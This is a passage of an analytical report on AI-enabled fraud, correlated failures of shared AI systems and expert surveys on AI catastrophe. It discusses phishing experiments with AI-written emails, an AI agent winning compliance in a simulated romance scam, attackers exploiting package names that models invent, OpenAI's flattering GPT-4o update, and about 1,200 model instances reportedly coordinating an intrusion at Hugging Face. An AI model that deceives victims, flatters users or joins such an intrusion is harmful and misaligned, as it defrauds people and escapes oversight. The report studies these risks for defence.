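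The AI-related label is new and loosely defined. A complaint qualifies if it mentions AI, so the count depends largely on what victims noticed. AI-related complaints account for 7% of losses from investment scams but only 1% of losses from business email compromise, in which criminals impersonate an executive or supplier. AI can easily write such emails, but the share may be low because an employee who pays a false invoice can't tell whether a person or a chatbot wrote the email.

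The count of AI-labelled scams could also be too high, because someone who loses money on a fake "AI trading robot" will probably mention AI whether or not the fraudsters used any. The FBI notes that all investment scams cost more than $8 billion, against $632 million for those with the AI label, and concludes that many victims don't realise AI was involved. That may well be true, but the same gap would appear if most investment scams used no AI.

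The average loss in AI-related complaints is about $39,900, nearly twice the average for all complaints. Much of this difference arises because investment scams, which cost victims far more than most frauds, make up 19% of AI-related complaints but only 7% of all complaints. Among investment scams alone, the average loss is about $145,000 in AI-related complaints, about 22% more than the overall average of $118,500.

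The most publicized frauds sometimes account for only a small share of losses. Victims reported losing just over $5 million to "distress" scams, in which criminals can use a cloned voice to imitate a relative in trouble, or about 0.02% of all losses reported to the FBI.

### How much fraud goes unreported?

Most victims never contact the federal authorities. In Gallup's *Americans Lost an Estimated $68 Billion to Scams in 2025* (2026), a survey of more than 5,100 adults, victims reported only 13% of scams to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) or federal law enforcement. According to TechSpot's *Online fraud is a $150 billion nightmare for Americans* (2026), the Consumer Federation of America adjusted for underreporting by multiplying the FBI's loss figures by 7.1, because an older survey had found that about 14% of victims contacted federal authorities. It estimated total losses of $148.2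 billion and AI-related losses of $6.3 billion.

Unreported losses are probably smaller than reported ones, so the multiplication probably overstates the total. The average complaint to the FBI involves $20,700, while Gallup's figures imply an average loss of about $4,500 per victim and a median of $500. People are presumably more likely to report large losses than small ones. The correction also multiplies any mistakes in the AI label.

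According to Fortune's *'What a fool I was'* (2026), people reported $15.9 billion in losses to the FTC for 2025, and the FTC estimates that the real total for 2024 was close to $200 billion.

| Source of the estimate | Losses in the United States | How it reached the figure |
|---|---|---|
| FTC reports | $15.9 billion | Losses people reported for 2025 |
| FBI | $20.9 billion | Losses people and businesses reported for 2025 |
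| GASA | $64.8 billion | Survey of 2,500 adults in early 2025 about the previous 12 months |
| Gallup | $68 billion | Survey of more than 5,100 adults about 2025 |
| Consumer Federation of America | $148.2 billion | The FBI's total multiplied by 7.1 |
| FTC estimate | Close to $200 billion | An estimate of real losses in 2024 |

The two surveys reach similar totals from very different figures. GASA found that 22% of American adults had lost money, an average of $1,087 each. Gallup found that 6% had, with an average loss about four times as large. The estimated numbers of victims differ by a factor of almost four, so the close agreement on the total is partly luck.

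### Where the $442 billion comes from

INTERPOL puts global fraud losses at $442 billion "in 2025 alone". In a footnote, it credits the figure to GASA, which commissioned an online survey of 46,000 adults in 42 countries and territories. For each country or territory, GASA multiplied the share of people who had lost money by the adult population and the average loss. Respondents in the United States answered questions about the previous 12 months in February and March 2025, so most of the American losses occurred in 2024.

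The total depends heavily on method. A year earlier, the Global Anti-Scam Alliance (2024) put worldwide losses at $1.03 trillion. The new figure is 57% lower, but GASA warns against comparing the two, because for the new one it stopped extrapolating to countries outside the survey and discarded at least the highest 2% of reported losses. Discarding those reports protects the average from typing errors and made-up claims, but it also removes some real victims, and a few fraud victims lose enormous sums.

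Online surveys have a different weakness in poor countries, where the people who answer them are likely to be richer than average. GASA calculates that losses to fraud equal 0.02% of annual economic output in Sweden, 0.2% in the United States and 11.3% in the worst-affected country, a share that is hard to believe.

Actual losses could be higher than $442 billion, because shame may stop people from admitting losses even in a survey, and the survey leaves out most of the world's countries. But the figure is one organisation's estimate for all scams, with or without AI, and repetition has made it look better established than it is. Wilson Center's *A Turning Point in Vienna*, for instance, attributes it simply to a new INTERPOL report.

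### Do gangs that buy AI earn more because of it?

Chainalysis, the cryptocurrency-tracing company where Burns Koven works, compared scams that had made visible payments to Chinese sellers of AI tools, such as face-swapping software, with scams that had not. Scams with such payments took an average of $3.2 million each, about 4.5 times the $719,000 average for the rest.

The 4.5-fold gap in average takings could come entirely from which gangs buy AI, rather than from any effect of AI. Suppose that large gangs take $4 million each and small gangs take $500,000, whether or not they use AI. If 77% of the gangs that buy AI are large, and only 6% of the others are, the buyers average about $3.2 million and the others about $710,000.

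Other results in the same testimony make this explanation more plausible. Scams that used phishing kits were 688 times as effective "in dollar terms" as ordinary scams, and those that bought social media accounts in bulk were 238 times as effective. These purchases may have caused some of the difference, since a gang can't message a million people without accounts. But it seems much more likely that the difference arises because big, professional gangs buy more of everything.

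The AI-linked scams also received about nine times as many payments a day and had about nine times the median daily revenue, so their payments seem to have been roughly the usual size. Either a chatbot that lets each worker handle more victims or a larger staff would produce this pattern.

Chainalysis could link a gang to AI only if the gang paid AI sellers in cryptocurrency. A gang that used a free chatbot, or paid by card, would count as having no link to AI. If AI does raise takings, this error would make the measured gap smaller than the true one, so not all of the bias inflates the gap. A better test would follow the same gangs before and after their first purchase of AI tools and compare them with gangs of similar size that bought none.

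INTERPOL gives the same 4.5-fold figure, but its footnote cites Chainalysis, so it is not independent confirmation. Chainalysis measured revenue, whereas INTERPOL's assessment estimates that AI-enabled schemes are 4.5 times more *profitable*, a stronger claim that would require knowing what the gangs spent. INTERPOL's press release (2026) omits the word "estimated" and doesn't mention Chainalysis.

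### What phishing experiments found

In experiments, researchers decide who receives which message, so the results don't depend on which gangs choose to use AI. Stephanie Carruthers of IBM reported an early experiment in *AI vs. human deceit* (2023). Her team wrote one phishing email for employees of a healthcare company, and ChatGPT wrote another. The team's email got clicks from 14% of recipients, compared with 11% for ChatGPT's. But her team usually needed about 16 hours to prepare such an email, while ChatGPT needed five minutes.

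A year later, the human advantage had disappeared in at least one test. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), Heiding, Lermen and colleagues sent emails to 101 volunteers. For one group, AI systems searched the internet for information about each person and wrote personalised emails without human help. In that group 54% clicked, the same share as for emails by human experts, compared with 12% for a generic phishing email. Each group had only about 25 people, so the 54% could easily be off by 20 percentage points in either direction, but the gap between personalised and generic emails is too large to be due to chance.

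The click rate depends heavily on the audience and the message. Reuters (2025) worked with Heiding to send chatbot-written emails to 108 older volunteers, and about 11% clicked.

Clicking is also a much smaller step than handing over one's savings. Gressel and colleagues came closer to a real romance scam in *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), where participants chatted for a week with human operators and an AI agent without knowing which was which. Participants complied with 46% of the agent's requests, compared with 18% of the human operators'. If that result holds in larger trials, AI raises the success rate in the profit formula as well as cutting the cost. However, the experiment was small, and nobody asked the participants for their savings.

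These experiments all used models that are now well behind the frontier, so the results probably understate what current systems can do. The experiments also didn't measure how many criminals use AI well, and a criminal who runs the same poor prompt thousands of times won't get the results a research team does.

### Spam, content farms and fake listeners

AI has spread faster in ordinary spam than in targeted fraud. In *Half the Spam in Your Inbox Is Generated by AI* (2025), the email security company Barracuda and researchers at Columbia University estimated that AI wrote 51% of the spam they examined from April 2025, but only 14% of the attempts at business email compromise. Criminals who write to one finance director at a time may have less need to save labour.

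A rise in the share of spam written by AI doesn't necessarily mean more spam. If spammers had sent the same number of emails from old templates, recipients would be no better off. Estimates of that share also depend on software that guesses whether AI wrote a text, and such software makes mistakes.

Estimates of how much new web content is AI-generated depend heavily on the definition. Ahrefs, which sells search-marketing software, found some AI-generated text on 74% of 900,000 new pages but judged only 2.5% to be entirely AI-generated (*74% of New Webpages Include AI Content*, 2025). The 74% can include pages by people who only used a chatbot to correct their grammar, as well as pages from a company that publishes 10,000 unread articles. Graphite, a marketing firm, used a different detector and counted articles that were mostly AI-written. Its *More Articles Are Now Created by AI Than Humans*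 (2025) found that these made up about half of new articles, a share that had stopped growing.

The profit formula explains why sites publish articles that few people read. Suppose advertising earns half a cent per view. An article that costs $50 to write needs 10,000 views to pay for itself, while one that costs 5 cents needs ten. Content farms, which are websites that publish articles in bulk for advertising money, can therefore cover any subject that a handful of people might search for. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, had counted 1,271 AI-generated news sites with little or no human oversight by May 2025. But Graphite also found that people had written about 86% of the articles that appeared in Google's search results. Much of the AI text on the web reached few readers.

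Music has the same gap between supply and audience. The streaming service Deezer reports in *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (2026) that it receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all uploads on peak days. These tracks make up only 1–3% of streams. In 2025 up to 85% of those streams were fraudulent, typically meaning that someone used automated accounts to play the tracks and collect royalties. If the 2025 proportion still holds, genuine plays of AI tracks could make up as little as 0.15% to 0.45% of Deezer's streams. Where a service pays royalties from a shared pool and fails to catch the fake plays, the main victims are other musicians.

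### When reading is the expensive part

Mass-produced text can do harm even if it never deceives anyone. Daniel Stenberg leads curl, a free program that many devices use to transfer data. Curl used to pay people who reported security flaws. In *Death by a thousand slops* (2025), Stenberg wrote that about a fifth of that year's reports were AI-generated rubbish, and that only about 5% of all reports had identified a real vulnerability. A report takes its sender a few minutes, but each one occupied three or four members of curl's seven-person security team for half an hour to several hours.

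False reports did damage even when nobody on the team believed them, because the team still had to check them, since ignoring a true one could leave millions of devices open to attack. The same problem could affect any institution with a duty to read what people send it, such as a court or a benefits office.

Curl stopped paying rewards at the end of January 2026. This set the payout in the formula to zero, so even a report that takes almost no effort would no longer be worth sending for the money. However, some skilled people may now look for flaws elsewhere.

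AI has also helped curl. In autumn 2025 the security researcher Joshua Rogers used AI tools to produce a long list of suspected flaws, which led the project to fix about 50 bugs. AI helped here because someone competent chose the tools and checked the results. As models get better at finding real bugs, more reports will deserve a reply. That should make the software safer, but it won't reduce the number of reports waiting for review.

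### What defenders can do

Banks and email services can change every part of the profit formula. A spam filter lowers the success rate, freezing a stolen transfer lowers the payout, and charging for new accounts raises the cost. But in the example of the 10-cent chatbot, the gang stops making money only when its success rate falls from one in 200 to less than one in 5,000, so defenders would have to stop 96% of the payments that victims now make.

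AI can help detect fraud by comparing a payment with the customer's usual behaviour before the money leaves. The US Treasury reported in 2024 that machine learning had helped it recover $1 billion from cheque fraud in one financial year. That is more than all the AI-related losses in the FBI's 2025 figures, but the two are hardly comparable because the Treasury was protecting government payments, not people's savings.

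Stopping honest people's payments is a serious drawback of fraud detection. If one payment in 10,000 is fraudulent, a bank's system that catches 96% of frauds and wrongly stops 1% of honest payments will stop about 100 honest payments for every fraudulent one. Burns Koven says that banks hesitate to limit what customers do with their own money, and asks regulators to tell banks when they may intervene.

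Some defences also lose their value when criminals automate. In 2024 the British phone company O2 introduced Daisy, an AI voice that poses as a chatty grandmother to keep scammers on the line. An hour with Daisy costs a gang $4 if it pays a caller that wage, but almost nothing if it uses a chatbot.

### Fraud was growing before AI

Losses reported to the FBI rose from $4.2 billion in 2020 to $10.3 billion in 2022, or about 57% a year, almost entirely before ChatGPT's release. They doubled again over the next three years, to $20.9 billion, but growth slowed to about 27% a year.

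Slower growth after ChatGPT doesn't prove that AI had no effect. The pandemic pushed much of life online in 2020 and 2021, and without AI the later growth might have been slower still. But the faster growth before ChatGPT must have had other causes, and these may explain some of the increase since. Cryptocurrency, which can move money across borders in minutes, is an obvious candidate. Complaints that mention it account for $11.4 billion of the 2025 total, nearly 13 times as much as those that mention AI. Burns Koven says cryptocurrency scams took more than $12 billion in each of the past five years, and expects the 2025 figure to pass $17 billion, which would be a record but not a dramatic increase.

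Fraud losses have also moved in opposite directions in countries with access to much the same AI. Losses in Britain rose by 33% in a year, according to City of London Police figures that INTERPOL cites, while losses in Singapore fell in 2025 to about $721 million. AI alone can't explain both changes, so policing, banking rules and public habits probably matter a great deal.

Volume is a poor guide to harm in fraud, too. Phishing and spoofing were the crimes most often reported to the FBI, accounting for 19% of complaints but only 1% of losses. Investment scams accounted for 7% of complaints and 41% of losses.

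### A bearable cost or the start of something worse?

Economies can bear fraud on this scale for a long time. Even $442 billion is well under 1% of the world's annual output, and fraud mostly moves money from one person to another rather than destroying wealth.

Fraud often does serious harm to its victims. In Gallup's survey, 46% of victims described the financial hardship to their household as moderate or severe. The Associated Press and the documentary programme FRONTLINE interviewed 58 victims for the investigation that Fortune published, and two of them had attempted suicide. Millions of such cases a year are a good reason to spend heavily on preventing fraud, whether or not it threatens civilisation.

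Fraud could also contribute to a catastrophe less directly, by paying for other threats or by making people distrust the channels that governments and banks would use in an emergency. INTERPOL describes a cryptocurrency scheme that took about $562 million from more than 100,000 people, and says investigators found several large accounts with possible links to terrorist financing. Many victims in Gallup's interviews said they had lost trust in online services, financial systems or digital communications. This loss of trust is the kind of slow damage Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis describes, but nobody has shown that it has made a country less able to cope with a crisis.

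Ordinary frauds are also spread out over time, whereas small failures become dangerous together when they happen at once. But somebody could use the same tools to convince a bank's customers, in one afternoon, that the bank was about to fail. That would be closer to sabotage than to theft, and the fraud totals don't measure the risk of it.

Governments are also responding to the problem. Representatives of more than 124 countries attended a fraud summit in Vienna in March 2026, and the Wilson Center says governments now treat fraud as a core security threat. This response is hard to reconcile with a gradual collapse that nobody resists, although it is too early to say whether it will reduce losses.

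On present evidence, fraud is a large and growing cost that societies can bear, and AI's share of it could be anything from a few percent to most of it. Curl's experience is minor compared with $442 billion in fraud, but it may be a better warning of institutional decay, because a flood of easily produced text led an organisation to withdraw one of its protections. If banks began closing their fraud helplines, or courts stopped accepting complaints from the public, for the same reason, that would strengthen the case for accumulative risk much more than any total of stolen money could.

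## Shared failures in systems already in use

Organisations that buy the same or similar AI products can end up sharing a weakness without meaning to. Each organisation sees only its own decisions, so the people it deals with may be the first to notice the shared weakness.

### People whom every system gets wrong

*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) proposed a way to measure shared failures. A person suffers "systemic failure" when every decision-maker they deal with misjudges them. The measure divides the actual rate of systemic failure by the rate expected if the decision-makers erred independently. Suppose three employers each wrongly reject 10% of good applicants. If their errors were independent, all three would reject the same good applicant one time in 1,000. If all three actually do so 20 times in 1,000, the ratio is 20.

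The paper used hiring as its example, but the researchers trained simple programs on census and credit records to predict such things as whether someone had a job or health insurance. Programs trained on the same people's records generally failed the same individuals more often than programs trained on separate records. The two sets of programs had almost identical error rates, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have shown the difference. Comparing racial groups would have missed most of it too, because the failures were concentrated among particular individuals much more than in any one group.

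Sharing a large pretrained model gave mixed results. On photographs, programs built on a shared model failed together less often than programs trained from scratch, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted.

*Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) moved on to commercial products. It used an audit of nine systems from Google, Microsoft, Amazon and others, three for each kind of task. The last two columns here apply the ratio to four of the paper's eleven test sets.

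| Test | Error rates of the three systems | All three wrong, if independent | All three wrong, in fact | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotions in faces | 28%, 34%, 39% | 3.8% | 15.2% | 4 |
| Spoken digits | 22%, 26%, 47% | 2.7% | 12.9% | 5 |
| Tone of Chinese takeaway reviews | 11%, 15%, 18% | 0.3% | 6.5% | 22 |
| Spoken commands | 2%, 3%, 8% | 0.004% | 1.0% | 260 |

The ratio is largest for spoken commands, where shared failures were least common. All three systems failed on only one command in 100, but switching brands would not have helped someone who gave one of those commands.

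Improvements to one product rarely helped people whom every product failed. Between 2020 and 2021, Amazon's system got a net 303 more takeaway reviews right. It corrected 78 that all three systems had misread, but it also began to misread 78 that the other two already got wrong. Across all the tests, 27% of the errors an improving system could have fixed were cases that every other system also got wrong, but such cases made up only 10% of the errors it did fix.

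Some cases are hard, an objection Jo and colleagues later raised to measurements of this kind. Toups and colleagues found that difficulty explained part of the pattern of shared failures. All three systems failed more often on faces whose emotion people disagreed about, but they also failed together on some faces that nearly everyone read the same way.

People also make mistakes in common. On 656 photographs of skin lesions, two dermatologists' errors overlapped more than those of two AI models. The dermatologists' overlap was about the same for every skin tone, but the models failed together more often on dark skin. On the darkest skin, both models were wrong 8.2 percentage points more often than they would have been if their errors were independent. Replacing doctors with these models might therefore reduce shared errors overall but concentrate the remaining ones on fewer people. Two models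 and two doctors are a very small sample. All these tests also used test material, so the systems' errors did not lead to any lost jobs or missed diagnoses.

### The Workday lawsuit

A lawsuit against Workday may eventually supply evidence from real hiring. Workday says more than 11,500 organisations use its personnel software. Derek Mobley, a job applicant, alleges that its screening tools blocked him from over 100 jobs before employers had considered him (Hale, 2026, *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening, faces California lawsuit*). He asked to represent everyone aged 40 or over who had applied through Workday since September 2020 and had not been recommended, according to the court in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

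In May 2025 the court let these applicants pursue the age claim together. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) explains that the standard at that stage was lenient, and Mobley only had to allege a "unified policy" of using Workday's system to score, sort, rank or screen people.

More than 15,000 people have since joined. On 10 November 2026, Workday asked the judge to break up that group and reject proposed new groups, which would add claims about race, sex and disability and could include millions of applicants. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the filings and gives 9 March 2027 as the hearing date. The court has not yet decided whether the software discriminated against anyone.

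Much of Workday's defence is, in effect, that its customers are not a monoculture. Workday says that two companies built the three disputed features, that the features learned from different data, and that each employer chooses whether to switch them on and how to set them. It also says that employers make the decisions, and that there is no evidence the features ever assessed most of the people who joined the case.

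Workday also points out that the applicants report rejection or silence both from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. This is limited evidence, because people who join a lawsuit about rejection will report a lot of rejection whether or not AI caused it. A better test would follow people who applied to several employers of each kind and check whether the 112 rejected the same people more often than the others did.

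Long runs of rejection don't prove much by themselves either. If every employer independently turned down 95% of applicants, about six in 1,000 people who each applied for 100 jobs would be rejected every time. In a pool of a million such applicants, nearly 6,000 would have a record like Mobley's without any shared software being involved. Researchers could see every firm's decision about every applicant in the simulated hiring described earlier, but nobody has published a comparable record for real firms.

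### When shared software does what its buyers want

The evidence on rents is much better, because researchers can see the prices. RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords. The Council of Economic Advisers' *The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing* (2024) estimated that landlords used it for nearly a quarter of American rentals in apartment buildings.

According to the US Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), two of RealPage's products drew on confidential records from competing landlords, including applications, signed leases and renewal offers. The department also alleged that built-in "guardrails" overrode the model in ways that tended to push rents above a competitive level. If the allegations are right, the software benefited the landlords who paid for it at their tenants' expense, without any malfunction.

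High rents alone wouldn't show that landlords using the same software are coordinating prices, because the software may also help them respond faster to demand. Calder-Wang and Kim (2026), in *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, tried to separate the two explanations with data on apartment buildings from 2005 to 2019. During the recession of 2008–2010, landlords with pricing software charged less than similar landlords without it and filled more of their flats, which suggests that the software did help them respond faster. But in neighbourhoods where more buildings used the same program, its users charged more and had more empty flats. Faster response alone wouldn't explain this, because it should have moved rents and occupancy in the same direction.

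A statistical model of renters' choices then favoured the idea that landlords using the same program set prices as if they were a single landlord. The researchers found no significant sign of this between users of the two main rival programs before RealPage bought its competitor in 2017. Having a second supplier therefore seems to have limited the harm. On benchmarks, however, models from different companies still shared many of their mistakes.

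Estimates of the cost vary a good deal:

| Source | Extra rent per home per month | Yearly total |
|---|---|---|
| Calder-Wang and Kim's paper | $25 | About $1.5 billion |
| Calder-Wang and Kim's slides | $53 | About $2.7 billion, for 4.2 million homes |
| Council of Economic Advisers | $70 | $3.8 billion |

The paper's total is a little high for its own inputs, since $25 a month for 4.2 million homes is $1.26 billion a year. The Council assumed coordination and estimated its cost, so its larger figure isn't separate evidence that coordination happened. Calder-Wang and Kim (2026) also warn in the slides that their results are "not forensic evidence of collusion or price fixing".

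In May 2026 a judge approved a settlement between RealPage and the Justice Department. It did not require RealPage to admit wrongdoing, and North Carolina is still pursuing its own case, WSOC-TV reports. RealPage may no longer use rivals' private data to recommend rents, apart from narrow exceptions, and the private data it trains its models on must be at least a year old. Landlords can still use the same program as their neighbours. The simulated traders in Dou, Goldstein and Ji's work kept profits high without sharing any data, so the settlement may not fully solve the problem.

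Private lawsuits against RealPage began only in 2022, after rent-setting software had been spreading for more than 15 years. An extra $25 a month is hard for a tenant to notice, and even harder to trace to the landlord's software.

### The same invented name from five models

Programmers usually get some of their code from ready-made packages, which they download by name from public registries. AI coding models sometimes recommend packages that don't exist, and a criminal who publishes malware under one of these invented names may reach everyone who trusts the recommendation.

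In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) gave five models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek the same programming requests in April 2026 and collected nearly 200,000 answers. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages they mentioned did not exist. The best commercial models of 2024 did about as well, so the best commercial models had improved little on this measure in two years. DeepSeek's open-weight model was no longer worse than the rest. Smaller models still do worse. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), eight models, some of them tiny, invented about 25% of the Python packages they recommended.

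The five models invented 2,282 different package names between them, and 104 of those names came from all five. Those 104 were less than 5% of the names but made up 42% of all mentions of nonexistent packages. An attacker who published a package under one of those names could therefore reach customers of several AI companies.

These names may have ordinary causes. More than half of the 104 are one character away from the name of a real package, so a tired programmer might make the same mistake. Churilov suggests that others come from tutorials that call a package by an informal name. An earlier version of the study reported 127 shared names, but Churilov later removed 26 because the models had written correct code.

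The mistakes also recur. The security company Socket summarises a follow-up to the original 2024 research, in which researchers took requests that had produced invented package names and repeated each one ten times. 43% of the names came back every time. Willison's *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations* describes how the researcher Bar Lanyado published a harmless package under one such name and saw 30,000 downloads in three months. Some of those were probably automated, but a criminal would have needed only a few real ones to do harm.

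Criminals seem to have made little use of this so far. Within about six months, somebody had registered 25 of the 2,282 names, or about 1%, and at least one of those packages contained malware. Researchers and defenders also register such names to block them. The models also recommended at least 23 names that had hosted malware before the registries removed it.

Checking that a package exists before installing it protects a developer only until a criminal publishes something under the name the model invented. Registries can help more, because banning a name protects every user of every model. Python's registry told Churilov that, under its existing rules, outsiders could register only 41 of the names on the earlier list.

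### What financial regulators fear

Shared mistakes are especially dangerous in finance because one firm's forced sale lowers the value of what other firms own. In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that a weakness in widely used models could lead many firms to misjudge the same risk, as lenders did before the 2008 crisis. It also warned that trading systems might take similar positions and then all sell during a panic.

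In October 2025 the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the world's financial system for the G20 countries, found that many authorities were at an early stage of tracking this kind of dependence and lacked enough comparable data. In January 2026 a committee of the British parliament urged the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority to run stress tests based on an AI-driven market shock.

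None of these warnings describes a loss that shared AI models have already caused. Human review may be one reason. A survey published by the two British regulators in November 2024 found that three-quarters of financial firms were using AI, but only 2% of AI uses involved fully autonomous decisions. In the rest, a shared mistake would usually have to get past a person, although someone who approves hundreds of recommendations a day may not catch many mistakes.

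The flash crash of 6 May 2010 shows that trading programs can worsen one another's effects without sharing a model. According to the official US investigation, an investor set a program to sell about $4.1 billion of stock-index futures at a pace that depended on trading volume and ignored the price. High-frequency trading programs bought the contracts and quickly resold them to one another. This raised the volume, so the original program sold faster. In one 14-second period, the high-frequency programs traded more than 27,000 contracts but ended up holding only about 200 more than before. The Dow Jones index fell about 9% below its previous close. An automatic five-second pause in the futures market helped stop the fall, and the index recovered much of the loss within half an hour.

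AI agents could get into the same kind of loop as the trading programs in the 2010 flash crash, even if each one did roughly what its owner wanted. Exchanges halted trading and cancelled trades at absurd prices that day, but nobody can halt hiring across a whole country or cancel last year's rejections. The 2010 programs followed fixed rules, whereas a language model might recognise that a sudden fall made no sense and start buying. That would help, unless thousands of copies all decided the fall was justified and sold.

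### What the CrowdStrike outage has in common with AI

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that made its software look for a 21st value in a list of 20. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million Windows computers crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but staff had to repair many of the machines by hand, and Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days.

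Those 8.5 million machines were less than 1% of all Windows computers. The outage was so disruptive because they included machines at airlines, hospitals and banks. A model's overall market share is therefore a poor guide to how much harm its failure could cause, and regulators would need to know which essential services rely on it.

The comparison with CrowdStrike has limits. Its update crashed every machine that loaded it, whereas an AI model usually fails only on certain inputs, and a wrong answer doesn't normally stop the computer. A company that runs a closed model on its own servers can also restore the old version for everyone at once. People who run their own copies of an open-weight model would have to replace them themselves, as CrowdStrike's customers had to repair their own computers.

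The nearest AI equivalent to CrowdStrike's faulty update may be an April 2025 update to ChatGPT, in which OpenAI accidentally made its GPT-4o model much more flattering. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, and OpenAI started to withdraw the update after three days. The fault reached far more people than CrowdStrike's did, but most of them could ignore the flattery. They could not have ignored the fault as easily if the same model had been approving their loans.

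### Why has no AI failure been as large?

As of December 2026, there is no record of a shared AI model causing a failure on the scale of the CrowdStrike outage. The simplest explanation is that few essential services stop working when a model fails. If that is the main reason, this protection will weaken as organisations automate more decisions and lose the staff who could take over.

Timing also helps, because organisations with the same blind spot seldom encounter it on the same day. This protection should last longer, but it does nothing against a bad update or an attacker who finds the blind spot and exploits it everywhere at once.

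Large failures may also have gone unrecognised. The harm from monoculture that Kleinberg and Raghavan described would look like slightly worse hiring, rather than a whole crop wiped out by one disease, and would not appear in any list of incidents. Toups and colleagues add that organisations often cannot see each other's decisions, and that none of them is responsible for the combined result.

AI agents have not yet had a failure as large as the CrowdStrike outage, but companies have also used them widely for only a year or two. CrowdStrike's software had been on sale for about 11 years before that outage. Even if a failure of that size had a 10% chance of happening each year, there would be a 73% chance of going three years without one.

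### A group of identical agents

CBS News' *What is an "AI swarm"?* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 instances of OpenAI models coordinated in an intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. A group like this only partly fits either threat model, many weak systems or one highly capable agent.

If one instance could have done the same work given enough time, the other 1,199 mainly added speed, and the case doesn't fit the many-systems model. Whether it fits the single-agent model depends partly on whether the copies shared a goal. The instances were not weak systems in the usual sense, so the case is a poor guide to what many weak chatbots could do.

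Copies of one model differ from a human gang in that their restraint is correlated, as are their mistakes. Suppose 1,200 people are planning a crime, and each independently has a 1% chance of refusing and alerting someone. The chance that nobody does is about one in 170,000. If 1,200 copies always respond alike, and the model has the same 1% chance of refusing and alerting someone, the chance that none of them does is 99%. Real copies fall between these extremes, because they receive different inputs and their answers are partly random.

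Correlation could also help the developer, since training that made one copy refuse would probably make most of the others refuse too. But the developer would have to test this with other copies present, because good behaviour by a single agent did not reliably carry over to groups in Vaid's experiments.

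## What experts expect and where safety work goes

AI has not yet caused a catastrophe of either kind, so lawmakers and research funders rely partly on expert judgement. Experts disagree widely about which threat is greater, and their answers also depend on how a survey divides up the dangers.

### A survey from 2020

In August 2020, an online survey went out to 135 researchers at leading AI safety and governance organisations, and 75 (56%) replied. Respondents were to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and estimate how likely various explanations were. The survey is dated, since it predates ChatGPT by more than two years, but its questions contrasted one system with many unusually directly.

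The survey offered five scenarios and an "other" option. In one scenario, a single hostile system quickly becomes able to dominate the world. Two more came from Christiano's *What failure looks like*. In one of these, many systems pursue goals that are easy to measure, and in the other, many systems seek influence and eventually fail catastrophically. The remaining two were deliberate misuse of AI and a war made worse by AI.

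The median answer for each of the five scenarios was between 10% and 12.5%, and the median for "other" was 20%. So even in 2020, the typical specialist did not think a single dominant system was the most likely cause. Most respondents (69%) said they had lowered their probability for that scenario since entering the field.

Respondents disagreed a lot, despite the similar medians. For every scenario, at least one person gave a probability of 70% or more, while 89% of respondents gave 10% or less to at least two scenarios. They also weren't very confident, with a median rating of 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

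These percentages assume that a catastrophe has happened, so they don't measure how likely anyone thought one was. They also tell us little about weak systems, because a collapse caused by years of fraud and unreliable automation would probably have been counted under "other", with everything else the survey didn't list. Two years later, *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argued that discussions of existential risk should cover less powerful systems, including those already in use.

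### A larger panel in 2025

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 kinds of risk, including fraud, misalignment and interactions between AI agents. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and answer again. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025.

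Experts estimated how likely each risk in their own field was to cause a catastrophe by late 2030. A catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy or privacy. They gave one estimate assuming no new precautions against AI risks and another assuming cost-effective ones.

| Risk | Experts in this field | Chance of catastrophe without new precautions | With cost-effective precautions |
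|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 21% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 80 | 18% | 11% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 125 | About 17% | 9% |
| Competitive dynamics | 68 | 16.6% | 7% |

"AI pursuing its own goals" is the category closest to the single-agent model. "Competitive dynamics" is closer to the many-systems model and covers races that lead companies and states to release unsafe systems. The experts considered the two about equally dangerous if no new precautions are taken. The small gap between them is not meaningful, because the 95% confidence interval for competitive dynamics ran from 12% to 22%.

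The category with the highest estimate, "dangerous capabilities", isn't evidence for either threat model over the other, because it includes harm from criminals who misuse a capable model, from misaligned systems and from accidents. Multi-agent risks, such as collusion and cascading failures, were a separate category, which 109 experts counted among their fields. Neither that category nor fraud was among the five most severe risks or the five that stayed above 10% with precautions, but misalignment wasn't either.

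All the experts also chose the three risks that worried them most. If they had chosen at random, 12.5% of them would have picked each risk. In fact, 26.8% picked weapons and cyberattacks, and 23.5% picked power centralisation. Large-scale disinformation and the loss of a shared sense of reality were each picked by about 22%, so many experts were worried about the kind of slow damage Kasirzadeh describes. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth among these concerns but twentieth in the severity ratings, possibly because the severity scale did not capture what worried the experts about it.

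Some experts compared the threat models directly in written comments. One thought many narrow agents, each optimising something like profit or a power grid, were more likely by 2030 than a single superintelligence. That expert therefore expected many smaller harms rather than the good outcome or total disaster that a superintelligence might produce. Another feared the first very capable system less than many such systems coordinating faster than people could respond. A third saw interactions between agents mainly as a catalyst for other risks. The researchers selected these comments to illustrate the range of opinion, so the comments don't show how common each view was.

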